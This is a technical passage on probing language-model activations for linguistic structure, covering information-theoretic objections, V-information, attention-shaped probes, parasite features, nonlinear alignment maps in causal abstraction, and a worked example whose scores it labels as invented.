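*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* challenges the whole attempt to separate what a representation contains from what a probe learns. The argument assumes that a language model gives every token in every sentence a different activation. One can then, in principle, recover the sentence S from its activations R. By the data processing inequality, neither computing R from S nor recovering S from R can add information about a property T, so

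I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S),

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other. The two quantities must be equal. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much a sentence reveals about its syntax, which is a fact about language and not about the model.

The objection applies to untrained networks too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) shows that a randomly initialized transformer almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a trained transformer from an untrained one.

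The usual reply is that probes measure how easily a property can be extracted, and the 2020 paper's own results support it. Each of its estimates comes from the best of 50 deep probes. For Turkish parts of speech, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT's activations and 0.23 with fastText's context-free vectors. BERT's activations identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information as its fastText vector, and the true uncertainty cannot be higher with BERT. The paper attributes the discrepancy to limited training data. Even deep, well-tuned probes had therefore measured what they could learn to extract, not all the information present. The paper recommends that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

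One definition is V-information, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020. It measures how much knowing the activation lowers the best cross-entropy that probes in a family V can achieve. In the equality task, with all four cases equally common, V-information is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for quadratic ones. If a later layer writes the product ab along its own direction, V-information for linear probes rises to 1 bit. Computation can therefore increase V-information, although it can never increase mutual information.

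On this view, the gain over a linear probe measures how much more information another probe family can extract than the linear family can. The objection then no longer makes probing pointless, but the amount of information measured depends on the family V, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one family to another. Voita and Titov count the bits needed to describe the probe, and *Pareto Probing* reports accuracy at every level of complexity. Both methods avoid fixing one probe size, but their results still depend on how one measures complexity.

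### Matching the probe to a part of the network

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose measuring how much information a network component could extract by training a probe with the same form as that component. A linear probe suits the final readout. A bilinear probe with limited rank suits the scores inside an attention head, and a probe with one hidden layer resembles a transformer's feed-forward block if it is no wider than the block. No standard component compares an activation with stored examples through an RBF kernel, so the principle gives no particular reason to use an RBF probe.

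They tested the idea on syntax trees with a probe shaped like an attention head. It has new query and key matrices of the same size as the model's own. Its attention weights score each possible link between words. The probability of a tree is the product of its links' weights, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees. The matrix-tree theorem, a result from graph theory, allows that sum to be computed without listing the trees. Training raises the probability of the correct tree.

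A deep network estimated the total information at 31.2 bits per English sentence. The table shows how much the attention-shaped probe extracted at each model's best layer.

| Model | Best layer | Extracted bits | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The same probe extracted far less from an untrained network, so training had made the trees easier to read. Forcing K and Q to be equal, which makes the score symmetric as in a structural probe, reduced the best English result by 5 bits, to 23. On a geometric average, the symmetric probe gave the correct tree a probability about 32 times lower. Symmetric probes had therefore underestimated what attention could extract.

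The principle concerns only what a component could do with suitable weights. When Pimentel and colleagues used BERT's own attention weights instead of training new ones, no head produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The experiment doesn't rule out that several heads each use part of the tree. Unlike a real attention head, the probe also divides by the sum over valid trees, which gives it an advantage by ruling out impossible combinations of links, such as loops.

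### From decoding to use

A property can be perfectly readable without affecting the network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original, but a linear probe could still read gender from the neuron without error.

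Failing to decode something is equally poor evidence that a network doesn't use it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examined ten cases in which adding a vector steered a model to the right answer but the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to earlier activations, could not find it. A nonlinear probe found the answer in five of these cases, but no decoder the researchers tried could find it in the other five.

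To test whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the property in the activations and observe the output. This is simple for a linear score s = wᵀh + c. Adding (s* − s)w/‖w‖² to h changes the score to s*, and the edit is a multiple of w for every input.

For a quadratic score, the direction of steepest change is 2Qh + w (with Q symmetric), which varies with h. Different edits can also produce the same target score. For example, suppose a probe classifies whether a subject and verb have equal or different number. If both are singular, making either one plural changes the label from "equal" to "different". The two edits change different features and may affect later layers differently.

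To intervene on a nonlinear feature, we therefore need a full change of coordinates in which the feature is one coordinate, so that we can edit it and keep the others fixed. The change must be invertible so that we can turn the edited coordinates back into an activation. For example, if the feature is a point's distance from the origin of a plane, we can use polar coordinates. Changing the distance of the point (3, 4) from 5 to 10 while keeping its angle gives (6, 8). The edited activation should also resemble those the network normally produces, because we may learn little about the network's ordinary behaviour from its response to an unusual activation.

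### Alignment maps that fit almost anything

Causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm, uses such changes of coordinates, called alignment maps. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy one coordinate from the second activation into the first, and convert the result back to the original coordinates. They then check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output when they copy the corresponding variable in the algorithm. The share of copies that pass this test is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

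Passing this test means little if the map can be any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al.) proves that, under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. The set of inputs must be countable, and every layer must give each input a different activation and have activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables, and it must solve the task. Because each activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can send every swap to an activation that produces the required output.

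They showed that training can find such maps in practice. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The algorithm tracked the order of the names. In Pythia-410m, a nonlinear map with eight layers reached almost perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

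The proof does not cover maps of limited complexity or guarantee that a map will work on new inputs. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the learned map's accuracy was low. Accuracy on an ordinary test set did not reveal this problem, because the maps often worked on new sentences with familiar names. A nonlinear intervention therefore needs the same safeguards as a nonlinear probe, including a comparison with an untrained network, a limit on complexity, and test inputs that differ substantially from the training ones.

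Linear maps can mislead too. Suppose the inert neuron's value g records gender (−1 for male, +1 for female) and n controls the verb (−1 for singular, +1 for plural). An invertible linear map gives the new coordinates u = g and v = n − g. For "the man", g = −1 and n = −1, so u = −1 and v = 0. If we copy u = +1 from a sentence about a woman and keep v = 0, converting back gives n = u + v = +1, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". Gender appears to control the verb only because the map mixed gender and number, two unrelated directions, in v.

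Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature and report finding them in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. In the invented case, the error shows up in ordinary sentences, because the unedited model writes "is" after "the woman".

There is still little evidence that language models use nonlinear features. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that there is no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. Most such studies have searched only with linear maps, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. Both papers by Sutter and colleagues cite White and colleagues' kernel probe as evidence for nonlinear encoding, but the best version of that probe can find only trees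 that a linear structural probe can also find.

### A worked example with invented scores

The scores below are invented. A researcher probes one language model for each word's part of speech, whether the subject and verb agree, and the links in the syntax tree. In the agreement data, all four combinations of singular and plural subjects and verbs are equally common. The researcher has tuned the competing probes equally and found no memorization when testing them with random labels.

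| Task and measure | Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, accuracy (%) | Linear | 96 | 80 |
| Part of speech, accuracy (%) | Linear, rank ten | 95 | 66 |
| Agreement, AUROC | Linear | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Agreement, AUROC | Quadratic, CP rank one | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Agreement, AUROC | Full quadratic | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Agreement, AUROC | RBF kernel | 0.84 | 0.60 |
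| Agreement, AUROC | One hidden layer | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Tree links found (%) | Structural | 70 | 50 |
| Tree links found (%) | Structural with RBF distance | 74 | 51 |
| Tree links found (%) | Full bilinear | 77 | 55 |
| Tree links found (%) | Bilinear, rank 50 | 81 | 54 |

For parts of speech, the rank limit lowers the score by one point on the trained network and by 14 on the untrained one. So ten directions in the trained network hold nearly all the linearly readable information about the tags. The comparison cannot reveal nonlinear structure, because both probes are linear.

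For agreement, one product of two linear scores adds 0.33 on the trained network and only 0.03 on the untrained one, so training has made agreement recoverable by a single multiplication. To find out what the probe multiplies, the researcher trains separate linear probes for the subject's number and the verb's number, then multiplies their scores. If this product also reaches 0.85, the activations need only contain the grammatical number of each word to explain the quadratic probe's result. If it reaches only 0.70, the quadratic probe is using something else.

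The full quadratic probe can represent everything that the CP-rank-one probe can, so its lower score comes from how the probe was trained or from overfitting. If the researcher had tried only the full version, she would have underestimated what a quadratic probe can decode from the activations. The RBF probe's 0.84 adds no evidence of a more complex encoding, since one product already does as well. The hidden-layer probe has the highest score, but it also reaches 0.66 on the untrained network. Its score is therefore weaker evidence than the CP-rank-one probe's 0.85 about what the network learned in training.

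For tree links, the RBF distance scores four points higher than the ordinary one, but both distances give the same tree when they use the same matrix B. A linear map can therefore recover at least 74% of the links, and training with the ordinary distance missed some of them. The rank-50 bilinear probe scores another seven points higher, which shows that matching one word against another recovers links that these distance probes missed. The gain does not show why, because neither family contains the other and their objectives differ. The full bilinear probe can represent the rank-50 one, so it again must be training that makes it score four points lower.

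None of these scores shows that the model uses agreement. If the model can also judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the researcher can use the two linear directions to reverse the number of the subject, the verb, or both in the activations. If the model compares the numbers, reversing either one should reverse its judgement, and reversing both should leave it unchanged. This tests a nonlinear use of the features with only linear edits, so it needs no nonlinear alignment map.
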